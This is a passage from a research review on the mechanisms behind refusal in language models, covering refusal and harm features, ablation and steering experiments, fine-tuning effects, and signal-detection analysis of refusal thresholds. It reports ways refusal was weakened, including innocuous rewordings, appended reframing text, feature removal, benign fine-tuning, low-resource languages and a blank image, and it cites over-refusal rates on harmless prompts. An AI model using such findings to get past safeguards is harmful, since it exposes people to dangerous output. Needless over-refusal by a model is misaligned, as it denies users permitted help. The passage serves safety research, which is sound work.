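| Llama-3.1-8B | Random features | 19% | 0.04 |

This is good evidence that harm features drive refusal features. The labels "harm" and "refusal" are less reliable, because they depend on how many categories share a feature, not on what the feature means. The analysis also considered only features that resembled the refusal direction, so it excluded any harm features that did not.

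The same features show where the process fails when a model answers a harmful request. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests reworded to look innocent with plain versions of the same requests. When the rewording got the model to answer, the refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama. When the model still refused, they were only 18% and 10% weaker. After a successful rewording, the harm features fell by 49% in Gemma but by just 10% in Llama, so Llama's harm signal weakened much less than its refusal signal.

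Text added after an unchanged request can have a similar effect. Some additions that reframed the request lowered the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama, compared with about 50% in each model for suppressing the harm features directly. Like the low-scoring words that reduced refusal, this is evidence against a maximum rule. An additive rule can account for it by giving such text a negative weight. In one Gemma example, suppressing the harm features had much less effect when the added text was present. That looks like an interaction, but it could also be a floor effect, since the text had already left little refusal-feature activity to remove.

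### Interactions and redundancy among features

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for interactions directly in the same two models. They used a factorization machine, a formula that adds a term for every pair of features to an ordinary weighted sum:

ŷ = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its individual weight. The last term raises or lowers the score when features i and j are active together. Learning a separate number for every pair would take far too much data, so each feature i instead gets a short vector vᵢ of 20 numbers. The dot product of two features' vectors gives the size of their interaction. Without the last term, the formula is the weighted sum of the additive rule.

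The researchers trained the machine on about 520 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and it told them apart with 98% accuracy. They then searched for features whose vectors resembled those of features already known to matter for refusal. Removing the features they found made Llama answer at least 330 harmful prompts. Removing the features with the largest weights in a linear probe, which has no interaction term, made it answer 101. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the features interact "in a fundamentally non-linear manner".

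The comparison between the factorization machine and the linear probe is too uneven to support that. The search with the machine started from features known to affect refusal, while the search with the probe did not. The researchers also tried twenty list lengths for the machine and only four for the probe. The 98% accuracy doesn't show that the interaction terms were necessary either. The task was to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, not to predict refusal, and a plain weighted sum can often tell them apart too.

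There is also evidence that some of the features are redundant. An earlier stage of the search had found 110 features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma whose removal could end refusal, but 77 of the Llama features and 1,656 of the Gemma features were inactive on the prompts in question. Removing only the active features, rather than all of them, reduced the number of harmful prompts that Llama answered from about 600 to 372, out of 861, and the number for Gemma from about 280 to 103. Removing a feature that stays inactive has no effect, so some of the inactive features must have switched on once the others were gone.

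This is a problem for a simple sum. Suppose, for example, that features a and b each have a weight of 4, the threshold is 3, and b switches on only when a is missing.

| Features removed | a | b | Sum | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| a | 0 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| b | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both ends the refusal, so the effect of removing both is not the sum of the effects of removing each. Fitting a formula to undisturbed prompts would also reveal nothing about b, because b is never active in them. The last step in this example is still a sum with a threshold, but it is wrong to assume that every feature makes a fixed contribution that researchers can measure by removing it. If two harm cues in a prompt fed such a pair of features, the second cue would add nothing, and the model would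 appear to follow the maximum rule.

But the dormant features may not be reserves for detecting harm. In Llama, 74% of them became active on fixed template tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. That marker comes before the request, so a feature active there can't be responding to anything harmful in the request. The removal probably disturbed how the network handles the marker. In Gemma, the features became active on a wider range of tokens, so it is more plausible that they are reserves there.

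### What attention and MLP layers contribute

A coarser method traces whole components, meaning the attention part or the MLP part of one layer. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, applied it to four open models with up to 24 billion parameters. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the refusal direction at a given layer is the sum of what the earlier components contributed. The share of component c is

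α_c = (r_c · r) / |r|²

where r is the refusal direction and r_c is the component's mean output on harmful prompts minus its mean output on harmless ones.

Siu and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from the outputs of only 28% to 48% of the earlier components had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream itself. The components are also redundant, since leaving any single one out of a large intervention made almost no difference.

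In all four models, attention components had the largest individual shares. The outputs of several of them pointed towards refusal on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones they had no component in that direction or pointed against it. The MLP outputs generally pointed towards refusal on both kinds of prompt. Siu and colleagues call this MLP contribution a "tonic refusal signal", a steady push that attention strengthens or cancels depending on the prompt's content. In the additive threshold rule, a steady push is equivalent to a lower threshold θ, and the varying attention outputs would supply the cue scores.

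MLPs have a different role in Weng, He and colleagues (2026), *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. The study covers 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each consisting of a base model and the chat model that its developer trained from it. Instead of projecting onto a refusal direction, Weng and colleagues translated the residual stream into scores z for possible next tokens and compared refusal words with compliance words:

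refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z of refusal words) − log Σ exp(z of compliance words)

They computed this before and after each component, so the difference measures how much the component added. Separately, they trained linear probes to tell from each component's output whether the prompt was harmful.

The probes did better on attention outputs in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. But in every chat model, the MLPs contributed more than attention to the gap in refusal evidence between harmful and harmless prompts. Chat training didn't systematically improve the probes' performance, but in all 18 pairs it increased the MLPs' contribution to this gap and shifted it to later layers. In the median model, the last quarter of the layers accounted for 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution before chat training and 64% after it.

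Siu and colleagues find that MLPs push toward refusal almost regardless of whether the prompt is harmful, while Weng and colleagues find that the push depends on harm. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which layers they examined. Siu and colleagues examined only the layers before the one where the refusal direction works best, which is about halfway through each network. Weng and colleagues found the strongest MLP writing near the end. Middle MLPs could push steadily in the refusal direction while late ones make refusal words more likely only for harmful prompts. In the model that Zhang and colleagues examined, the late MLPs also wrote most of the shift caused by a stray harm word.

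Weng and colleagues tested whether the two stages are connected. They paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones. For each pair, they copied attention outputs from the harmful prompt's run into the harmless prompt's run, in selected layers and only at the position just before the answer. In another condition, they also reset later MLP outputs to their values from the undisturbed harmless run. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless prompts each model refused when it answered without written reasoning.

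| Model | Undisturbed | Attention outputs copied | Copied, with later MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |

In three of the models, attention outputs can cause refusal of a harmless prompt, and most of the effect passes through later MLPs. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the attention outputs changed nothing. In a separate test on the other three models, resetting the MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the internal effect, while resetting attention in the same layers removed at most 19%. Resetting randomly chosen sets of later MLPs also blocked 30% to 84% of the effect, so the MLPs' contribution doesn't depend on one particular layer.

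### Recognising harm and writing a refusal

A model could recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it if different parts of the network detect harm and produce the refusal. Zhao and colleagues argued for this separation in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). They found that models encode harmfulness at the end of the user's request and refusal at the end of the chat template. They also found that training a model to comply with harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal.

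A much larger test supports them. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight chat models by training them further on ordinary data, such as general instructions or maths problems. Such training can weaken refusal even though nothing in the data is harmful. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

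Before this training, the researchers fitted linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, one set at the last token of the request and the other at the last boundary token. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to every new version. The table gives the median distance between harmful and harmless requests, scaled so that the original model's distance is 1.

| Versions | Last token of the request | Last boundary token |
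|---|---|---|
| Refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |

In a version of the model that complied with 92% of harmful requests, the probe at the request still worked as well as before. At the boundary token, however, harmful requests had moved closer to the harmless ones, and those the model answered had moved the most. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful request in the original model, the median was 0.39 for the answered harmful requests and 0.62 for the refused ones. At the end of the request, the same answered requests were still at 0.95.

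In the versions with weakened refusal, the later signal, at the boundary token, had become weaker but still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe there gave a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one at least 98% of the time. With the original threshold, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests, but a lower threshold would have caught most of them.

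These results are correlations, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the compliance or that the model uses the information their probes detect. The near-perfect scores at the request also depend partly on the test prompts, since the harmful and harmless ones came from different collections. The original model's probe at the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new collections, while the probe at the boundary token flagged 97% to 99%. But the boundary-token probe also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 1% to 6% for the probe at the request. The signal at the boundary token thus resembles the model's tendency to refuse, including its mistakes, while the signal at the request is closer to the content of the request.

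*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026), a study of several languages, found a similar split in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers have many small MLPs, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Models of this kind often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a less common language.

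In the middle of the network, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was almost the same in all six languages tested, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the others. The change that accompanies a refusal was nearly at right angles to that direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10 in any layer. This change developed mostly in the later layers, growing in length from 2 in layer 4 to 82 in layer 18, the last.

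Activity along one direction can cause activity along another at right angles to it, because later layers can turn one into the other. Kompella and Mahajan took malicious prompts that the model had answered and added the harm direction in layer 10 at every step of the answer. The model then refused 65% of them, but only 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of the same length produced refusal about 13% of the time. In a single pass through the network, the added harm direction raised the probability of refusal words for a few layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output.

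Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm, but a weaker harm signal could also explain it. The distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the harm direction was 37 in English but 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. If refusal requires the signal to pass a threshold, a weaker signal in the same direction would be enough to produce fewer refusals. That would also explain why adding more of the harm direction restored refusals.

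The last attention layer of Sarvam-30B reduces refusal. Halving its output made the model refuse 54% of the malicious prompts it had previously answered, with only a small loss of fluency. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had a late attention layer that reduced refusal, about as strongly as the main expert layer promoted it. Refusal in these models thus depends on the balance of positive and negative contributions, which fits a signed sum better than a maximum, although the contributions come from layers, not separate cues.

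### One refusal direction or several

The best evidence that a single direction controls refusal is still the experiment by Arditi and colleagues, in which one direction could switch refusal on or off in 13 models. The finding that many different harm words shift the network's activations in nearly the same direction also supports this.

Joad and colleagues provide much of the evidence against a single refusal direction. Their eleven categories of refusal include refusals of requests that are harmful, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly unrelated. The researchers then removed one direction at a time from three models. In 27 of the 33 tests, less than a quarter of refusals across all the categories turned into answers. If all refusals depended on the same direction,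 removing any good estimate of it should have turned more of them into answers.

But when Joad and colleagues computed one direction from a mixture of all eleven categories, removing it turned 70% to 87% of the refusals into answers, so the categories have a lot in common. The shared part seems to be a small core of SAE features that recurs across the categories. A long tail of other features appears in only a few categories and affects the style of the refusal, for example by adding a legal disclaimer. Steering along any of the directions strengthens the core, which would explain why they all produce nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

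*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes several independent directions that can each control refusal, arranged in what it calls concept cones. The fine-tuning results also can't be explained by a single direction. Cao and colleagues computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at two positions, the end of the request and the last boundary token. In the versions with weakened refusal, the direction from the last boundary token kept a median of only 43% of its separation between harmful and harmless prompts, while the direction from the end of the request kept all of it.

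These findings are compatible if one direction is enough to control refusal but not enough to describe everything that leads to it. For the combination rule, the open issue is whether different kinds of harm meet in the same direction before the network applies a threshold. Suppose a prompt contains a cue for fraud and a cue for violence, each adds 2 along its own direction, and refusal requires 3 along either one. With c for the cosine similarity between the two directions, the total along each is

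2 + 2c

If the directions are the same, the total is 4 and the model refuses. If they are unrelated, the total is 2 and the model answers, as it would if it took the maximum over kinds of harm. At similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, the total is between 2.8 and 3.2, so the model could either refuse or answer. Two cues for the same kind of harm would total 4 in every case. Steering along one direction at a time can't distinguish these possibilities, because it never combines two kinds of evidence.

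### Why one harmful request per prompt is not enough

Component tracing has a similar limitation. Siu and colleagues took their harmful prompts from benchmarks of single, short requests, and the other tracing studies mostly use the same type. When a prompt contains only one harmful cue, the maximum and the sum are equal, and the average can be distinguished from them only if the experimenter varies the amount of harmless text. The traced path from harm to refusal could therefore look the same under all three rules.

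The components' contributions add up because the residual stream is a sum by construction, so this doesn't show that the model adds the cues together. An attention head might respond only to the strongest of five cues, and its output would still be one term in the sum. The shares α_c measure how much each component contributed, but not how much each cue did. They also come from averages over hundreds of prompts, which can hide a feature that responds only to a particular combination of cues.

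A test of the rule would need four versions of each prompt, with neither cue, only cue A, only cue B, and both. If R is the projection onto the refusal direction, or the log-odds of refusal, the interaction is

I = R(both) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

Under the additive rule, I is zero. If R follows a maximum and a prompt without cues scores 0, I is minus the weaker cue's score, because adding that cue to the stronger one doesn't change R. Under the composition rule, I can take any value, but it should change when the relation between the same two cues changes. The weapon example from Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closest to testing this prediction, but it is one case in one model.

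## Graded severity and the position of the refusal threshold

Experiments on how cues combine work best near a model's refusal threshold. One way to find it is to write requests at several levels of severity and see where refusals begin. The refusal rate might rise gradually from level to level, or jump from near zero to near 100%.

### Refusal across five levels of harm

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, sorted 300 requests on ten sensitive topics into five levels, from clearly safe (level 1) to clearly harmful (level 5). Each request had two paraphrases. Four models responded to all three versions: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

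The models refused 0.3% of the borderline requests at level 3 and 57% of the "likely harmful" ones at level 4. This increase may not reflect a sharp threshold, because the levels only rank requests by severity. The step from 3 to 4 may be much larger than the step from 2 to 3, and the requests also differ in wording.

Gondil also calculated a refusal rate for each request. At most one request per model had a rate between 40% and 60%, and the paper concludes that models nearly always comply or nearly always refuse, with "relatively sharp transitions" between the two. However, most requests had only three answers, so their refusal rates could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% and could not fall between 40% and 60% whatever the models did.

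GPT-5.2 gave mixed results, refusing some versions and answering others, for 75 of the 300 requests, compared with 32 to 38 for the Claude models and 18 for Llama. If a model refuses each of three versions independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is 3p(1 − p), or 75% when p is one half. One hundred requests with even odds would therefore produce about 75 mixed results, so GPT-5.2 could have had even odds of refusing on as many as a third of the requests. It could also have responded consistently to each version but differently to different paraphrases. Three answers per request aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

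### Raising severity while holding the wording nearly fixed

A better test changes the intent of a request and little else. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a severity ladder that does this, with five levels that share one sentence frame. In an illustrative example about money, level 1 is a household budget, level 4 is hiding income from the tax authority, and level 5 is laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale.

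OLMo-3-7B, an open model, refused only slightly more often as the requests became more severe. From level 1 to level 5, its refusal rates on the harmful versions were 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17%. The sample was tiny (17% is what one refusal in six would give), so a single answer could change the order of the levels. Still, the model did not refuse most of the worst requests, although it refused 62% of a separate set of 100 harmful requests.

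Reblitz-Richardson proposes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal and are unaffected by much of what the model represents about right and wrong. To test this, the researcher took matched pairs of requests and copied part of the model's internal state from one request to the other, limited to a chosen number of directions that separate moral from neutral text. The table shows how much of the effect of copying the whole state was reproduced by the partial copy.

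| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, more than copying all sixteen moral directions did. The difference between judgement and refusal is uncertain, because the study had only 42 pairs for refusal and a confidence interval for a closely related difference included zero.

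How closely refusal follows intent, and how abruptly, seems to depend on the model. Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten requests with harmful intent, and in a similar copying test the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on its refusals. It also had a middle range, with refusal rates between 40% and 70% at three finely spaced levels of severity. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons before it answers, only 5.6% of the harmful requests fell in the middle range, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the model's refusal "a step function".

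### Sensitivity and criterion

A model may refuse more harmful requests because it distinguishes them better from harmless ones (higher sensitivity) or because it refuses on less evidence of harm (a lower criterion). Signal detection theory separates the two by also using the refusal rate on harmless requests. It assumes that each request produces some amount of evidence of harm and that the model refuses when this amount exceeds the criterion. It also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed among both harmless and harmful requests, with the same spread but a higher mean among the harmful ones.

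Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a share into the matching position on a standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the mean harm scores of harmful and harmless requests. The criterion, c, is the position of the refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between those means. A lower c means the model refuses more of both harmful and harmless requests.

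For example, a model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones has d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. In the next table, d′ stays at 2 and only the refusal threshold changes.

| Criterion c | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 16% | 0.1% | 16 |
| +1 | 50% | 2% | 48 |
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 68 |
| −1 | 98% | 50% | 48 |
| −2 | 99.9% | 84% | 16 |

The gap between the two refusal rates varies greatly from row to row, even though the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests equally well in all of them. In the additive threshold rule, moving the refusal threshold changes θ but not the cue scores.

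The same formulas can describe other decisions, so the meaning of a published d′ depends on what the researcher counted. Gondil asked each model in a separate chat whether it would refuse a request, and reports d′ values of 2.4 to 3.5 for how well the models predicted their own refusals. These values don't measure how well the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In 60 cases Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that it would refuse but then answered, and in only 3 cases it predicted that it would answer but then refused. It apparently had a lower threshold for predicting a refusal than for refusing.

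### A blank image moves the threshold

An input that carries no evidence of harm can also move the refusal threshold. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench, none of which mentioned an image. They tested 17 open models that accept both text and images, five of them with written reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings.

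The image clearly shifted the criterion in 17 of the 22 settings, towards more refusal in 10 and less in 7. For Gemma-3-12B, the change was almost entirely a shift in criterion. With the image, its refusals rose from 76.9% to 92.5% on harmful requests and from 4.5% to 15.6% on harmless ones. Calculated from these rates, the criterion c fell from 0.48 to −0.21, while d′ rose only from 2.43 to 2.45.

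Some of the changes were large enough to matter in use. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40% of the harmless requests without the image and 74% with it. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 62% of the harmful requests without the image and only 29% with it. In 14 settings the image clearly changed the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, and in each of these the two rates either both rose or both fell. Sensitivity showed no clear change in 11 of the 22 settings, fell in 8 and rose in 3.

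The image's content made little difference. Across the settings, the shift caused by a single photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift caused by the blank image. Neutral text of the same token length had a much smaller or opposite effect in 11 of the 15 settings where the researchers compared them.

In most settings the image came after the request, so it could not affect how the network processed the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues blocked later positions from attending to the image, which removed some or all of the shift in four of the five models tested. In one model they also added the image's internal effect to 100 requests without an image, and the model refused 21 more of them. The image therefore seems to affect the final decision after the network has read the request.

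A rise in refusals when a blank image is added is hard to reconcile with two of the candidate rules. Under a maximum rule the image should change nothing, and under a plain average it could only lower refusal by diluting the harm. An additive rule can treat the image as a change in the threshold. The composition rule could also fit if the image changes what the model takes the request to mean, but it is not obvious why a blank image would do that.

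### System prompts mostly change the criterion

Developers can also try to move the threshold through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt. These included instructions to prioritize direct answers and instructions to prioritize refusing unsafe requests. Each kind came in a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a default action for unclear cases.

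| System prompt | Criterion c | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.51 | 2.36 |
| Explicit | 0.44 | 2.35 |
| Explicit, with a default action | 0.36 | 2.41 |

Clearer instructions made the models refuse more without a significant change in sensitivity. The kind of prompt had a larger effect, with an average criterion of 0.55 under prompts to answer and 0.30 under prompts to refuse. The criterion was lower under prompts to refuse in all 13 models. Sensitivity also varied with the kind of prompt, from 2.25 to 2.46, but less consistently. After allowing for the other factors, the kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the remaining variance in the criterion and 8% of the remaining variance in sensitivity.

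At the average sensitivity of about 2.37, lowering the criterion from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusal of harmful requests from about 74% to 81% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. The blank image moved the criterion by more than this in 14 of the 22 settings. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and requests, but an irrelevant image can apparently shift the criterion more than an instruction to refuse.

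The study has several weaknesses. The three most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 requests each under every prompt, compared with 850 for the ten open models. The judge was a small model that saw only the answers, and it agreed with a human rater on 69% of 105 of them. Both this study and the image study assume that the evidence varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. If it doesn't, moving the refusal threshold alone will change the calculated d′, so some of the smaller changes in sensitivity may not be real.

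For hosted models, a refusal rate can combine two thresholds. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that the model writes from requests that the provider's classifier blocks. On the hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for about three quarters of what looked like over-refusal by the model.

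### Refusal and over-refusal under steering

Steering moves the refusal threshold by changing the model's activations. The steering curve for Gemma-2-9B near the start of this article comes from steering along a direction built from SAE features. Joad and colleagues also steered the model along eleven directions computed directly from its activations, using the same kind of balanced test set. The table shows the results for a direction from general safety refusals and one from refusals of incomplete requests. The steering strengths in the table are not on the same scale as those for the SAE features.

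| Strength | Safety direction: harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap | Incomplete-request direction: harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 95% | 25% | 70 | 94% | 20% | 74 |
| 30 | 97% | 59% | 38 | 92% | 38% | 54 |
| 60 | 100% | 99% | 1 | 94% | 47% | 47 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 98% | 88% | 10 |

The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts is widest at a strength of 10 and closes at both ends, for different reasons. At high strengths, the model already refuses nearly all the harmful prompts, so only refusals of harmless prompts can still increase. The gap shrinks in the same way in the lower rows of the signal detection table, although sensitivity stays the same. Both directions reach this point, but the safety direction does so at a lower strength than the incomplete-request direction.

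The gap is zero at zero strength only because the researchers balanced the test set that way, so this starting point doesn't measure the model's usual sensitivity.

Signal detection theory does not explain the first step of the curve. A push towards refusal should raise both rates, but refusals of harmless prompts fell from 50% to 25% or less. Prompt selection may partly explain this. Half of the harmless prompts were included because the model had wrongly refused them, and if many of those were close calls, a small disturbance could correct more mistakes than it caused. But weak steering with SAE features did not produce this fall, so the direction itself may also carry information that helps the model recognise harmless prompts.

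### A gradual average can hide abrupt decisions

All these curves average over many prompts, so a gradual rise doesn't show that refusal becomes gradually more likely for each prompt. Suppose ten prompts each flip from never refused to always refused, the first at dose 1, the second at dose 2, and so on. Their pooled refusal rate rises from 0% to 100%, by 10 points per dose. The curve would be the same if the refusal probability of every prompt rose by 10 points per dose.

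| Dose | Pooled refusal rate, both groups | Two answers to one prompt agree: abrupt group | Two answers to one prompt agree: gradual group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 100% | 68% |
| 5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 68% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Telling the two groups apart requires sampling several answers to each prompt. At dose 5, the model always refuses five of the prompts in the first group and never refuses the other five, while it refuses each prompt in the second group half the time.

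Real prompts probably combine both patterns. Suppose each prompt's refusal probability follows a cumulative normal curve of width s around its own threshold, and the thresholds have a standard deviation of t. The pooled curve then has the width

√(s² + t²)

If the spread of thresholds across prompts, t, is 2, the pooled width is 2 when every prompt flips abruptly (s = 0) and only 2.06 when s is 0.5. A pooled curve is therefore almost useless for measuring s when prompts differ widely in their thresholds.

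The refusal rates from Gondil's levels, from Joad and colleagues' steering, and from steering along the harm-word direction are all pooled in this way. The same caution applies to S-shaped curves that plot refusal against the number of examples in a prompt. Zhang, Feng and colleagues took one answer per request at temperature 0, so the spread of evidence in their formulas is mostly variation between requests, not uncertainty about any one of them.

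Some studies test individual prompts by sampling each one repeatedly. When Larsen ran each prompt with five random seeds at a temperature of 1, the judge's label changed between runs for 12% to 24% of the prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token, the label still changed for 5% to 12%, partly because of small numerical differences between runs and partly because the judge was inconsistent. The models refused most of the prompts almost every time, and a smaller group had variable results. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* filtered 7,664 prompts and kept between 9 and 144 per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered.

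*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) also draws ten answers per prompt, but its prompt-level measure is the share of normally refused prompts that get at least one coherent answer in ten tries. This is useful for judging risk but too coarse to show how likely the model is to answer a given prompt. A prompt that the model answers 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being counted, and one that it answers half the time is almost certain to be counted.

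Like the result for GPT-OSS-20B, the small number of prompts that draw both refusals and compliant answers suggests that many individual decisions are fairly abrupt. But benchmark prompts tend to be plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so few would be near the threshold even if the probability of refusal rose gradually with severity. A direct test would raise the severity of one request in small steps and sample many answers at each step to plot the refusal rate. The log-odds of a refusal opening, which Arditi and colleagues use as a refusal score, would give a version of the same curve with less computation because it requires no sampling.

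## Harmful material inside a harmless task

In the experiments so far, the harm was mostly in the request itself. But people also ask models to do harmless tasks, such as translation, on text that contains all the harm cues. A model that decided based only on these cues would respond the same way whatever the user wanted done with the text.

### Nine tasks on harmful text

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested nine models on 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, such as hate, self-harm and violence. A model without safety training wrote the texts, which average about 311 tokens. The researchers kept only those that OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content, flagged. Each model performed nine tasks on every text, producing 12,213 outputs. The researchers used the same classifier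 to judge these outputs.

Let y(i, t) be 1 if the classifier flags the output for text i and task t, and 0 otherwise. The two main measures are

harmful outputs per text = y(i, 1) + … + y(i, 9)

harmful-output rate of a task = [y(1, t) + … + y(1357, t)] / 1357

The first runs from 0 to 9. Its averages differ widely between models.

| Model | Harmful outputs per text, out of nine |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.04 |
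| Qwen3 | 3.94 |
| Vicuna | 3.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.91 |
| Gemma | 1.06 |
| Llama 2 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 |

Both measures count the same outputs, so each model's average in this table should be nine times its average rate per task. This is true for Qwen3 (9 × 0.438 = 3.94). For Llama 3, the published task average of 0.043 would give 0.39 instead of the 0.18 in the table, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Llama 3 still has the lowest score on both measures.

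The number of harmful outputs also depended on the kind of harm. Averaged over the models, a text with graphic violence led to 4.8 harmful outputs, while a hateful text led to 0.9. The differences between tasks were also large.

| Task | Average of nine models | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 51% | 96% |
| Summarize | 40% | 74% |
| Explain with examples | 35% | 77% |
| Write a story based on the text | 33% | 40% |
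| Polish | 32% | 42% |
| Extend | 27% | 43% |
| Suggest how to spread the content | 15% | 20% |
| Write posts in the same style | 10% | 2% |
| Write posts on the same topic | 7% | 0.4% |

The last three tasks are harmless only when considered without the text. For example, asking for posts about a fictional ethnic group in the style of a hateful text amounts to asking for hate speech. The low rates for these tasks might mean that models detect the combined meaning of the instruction and the text, as the composition rule predicts.

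A simpler explanation for part of the difference between tasks is that some copy more of the harmful text than others. A faithful translation of a harmful text is itself harmful, while a new post on the same topic may not be. The classifier had also selected the texts, so it was likely to flag any output that stayed close to them.

For the same reason, subtracting these rates from 100% does not give the refusal rate. A model can avoid harmful output without refusing, for example by describing a text's slurs in neutral terms. It can also decline a task and then offer a "more polite" version that is still harmful. The rates are also uncertain because the classifier matched human labels on only about 80% of 600 outputs.

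### Length, share, position and variety

Chu and colleagues then varied the harmful text itself, using six of the models and 94 hateful texts, each shortened to a passage of about 100 tokens. Two annotators labelled the outputs by hand because varying the text also affected the classifier's accuracy. The results below are for translation.

- **Length.** Repeating one harmful passage made little difference in four models. Harmful output rose by up to 8 percentage points in Llama 2 and 21 in Llama 3, but only as the text approached the longest input tested (about 2,000 and 4,000 tokens).
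- **Share.** Each text had ten passages, with copies of the harmful one first and harmless news text after. Going from one harmful passage to ten lowered harmful output by 49 points in Gemma, 34 in Llama 2, 32 in GPT-4 Turbo and 29 in Llama 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything at any share.
- **Position.** With one harmful passage among five, harmful output peaked at 80% for Llama 3 when the passage came third and at 51% for Llama 2 when it came fourth. Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo produced the least when it came last.
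- **Variety.** Replacing five copies of one harmful passage with five different harmful passages lowered harmful output by 30 points in GPT-4 Turbo. Gemma and both Llama models changed in the same direction.

The tests of length and share are more informative together than separately. Suppose a harmful passage scores 1 and a harmless one 0.

| Text | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful passage alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
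| Ten copies of it | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| One harmful and nine harmless passages | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

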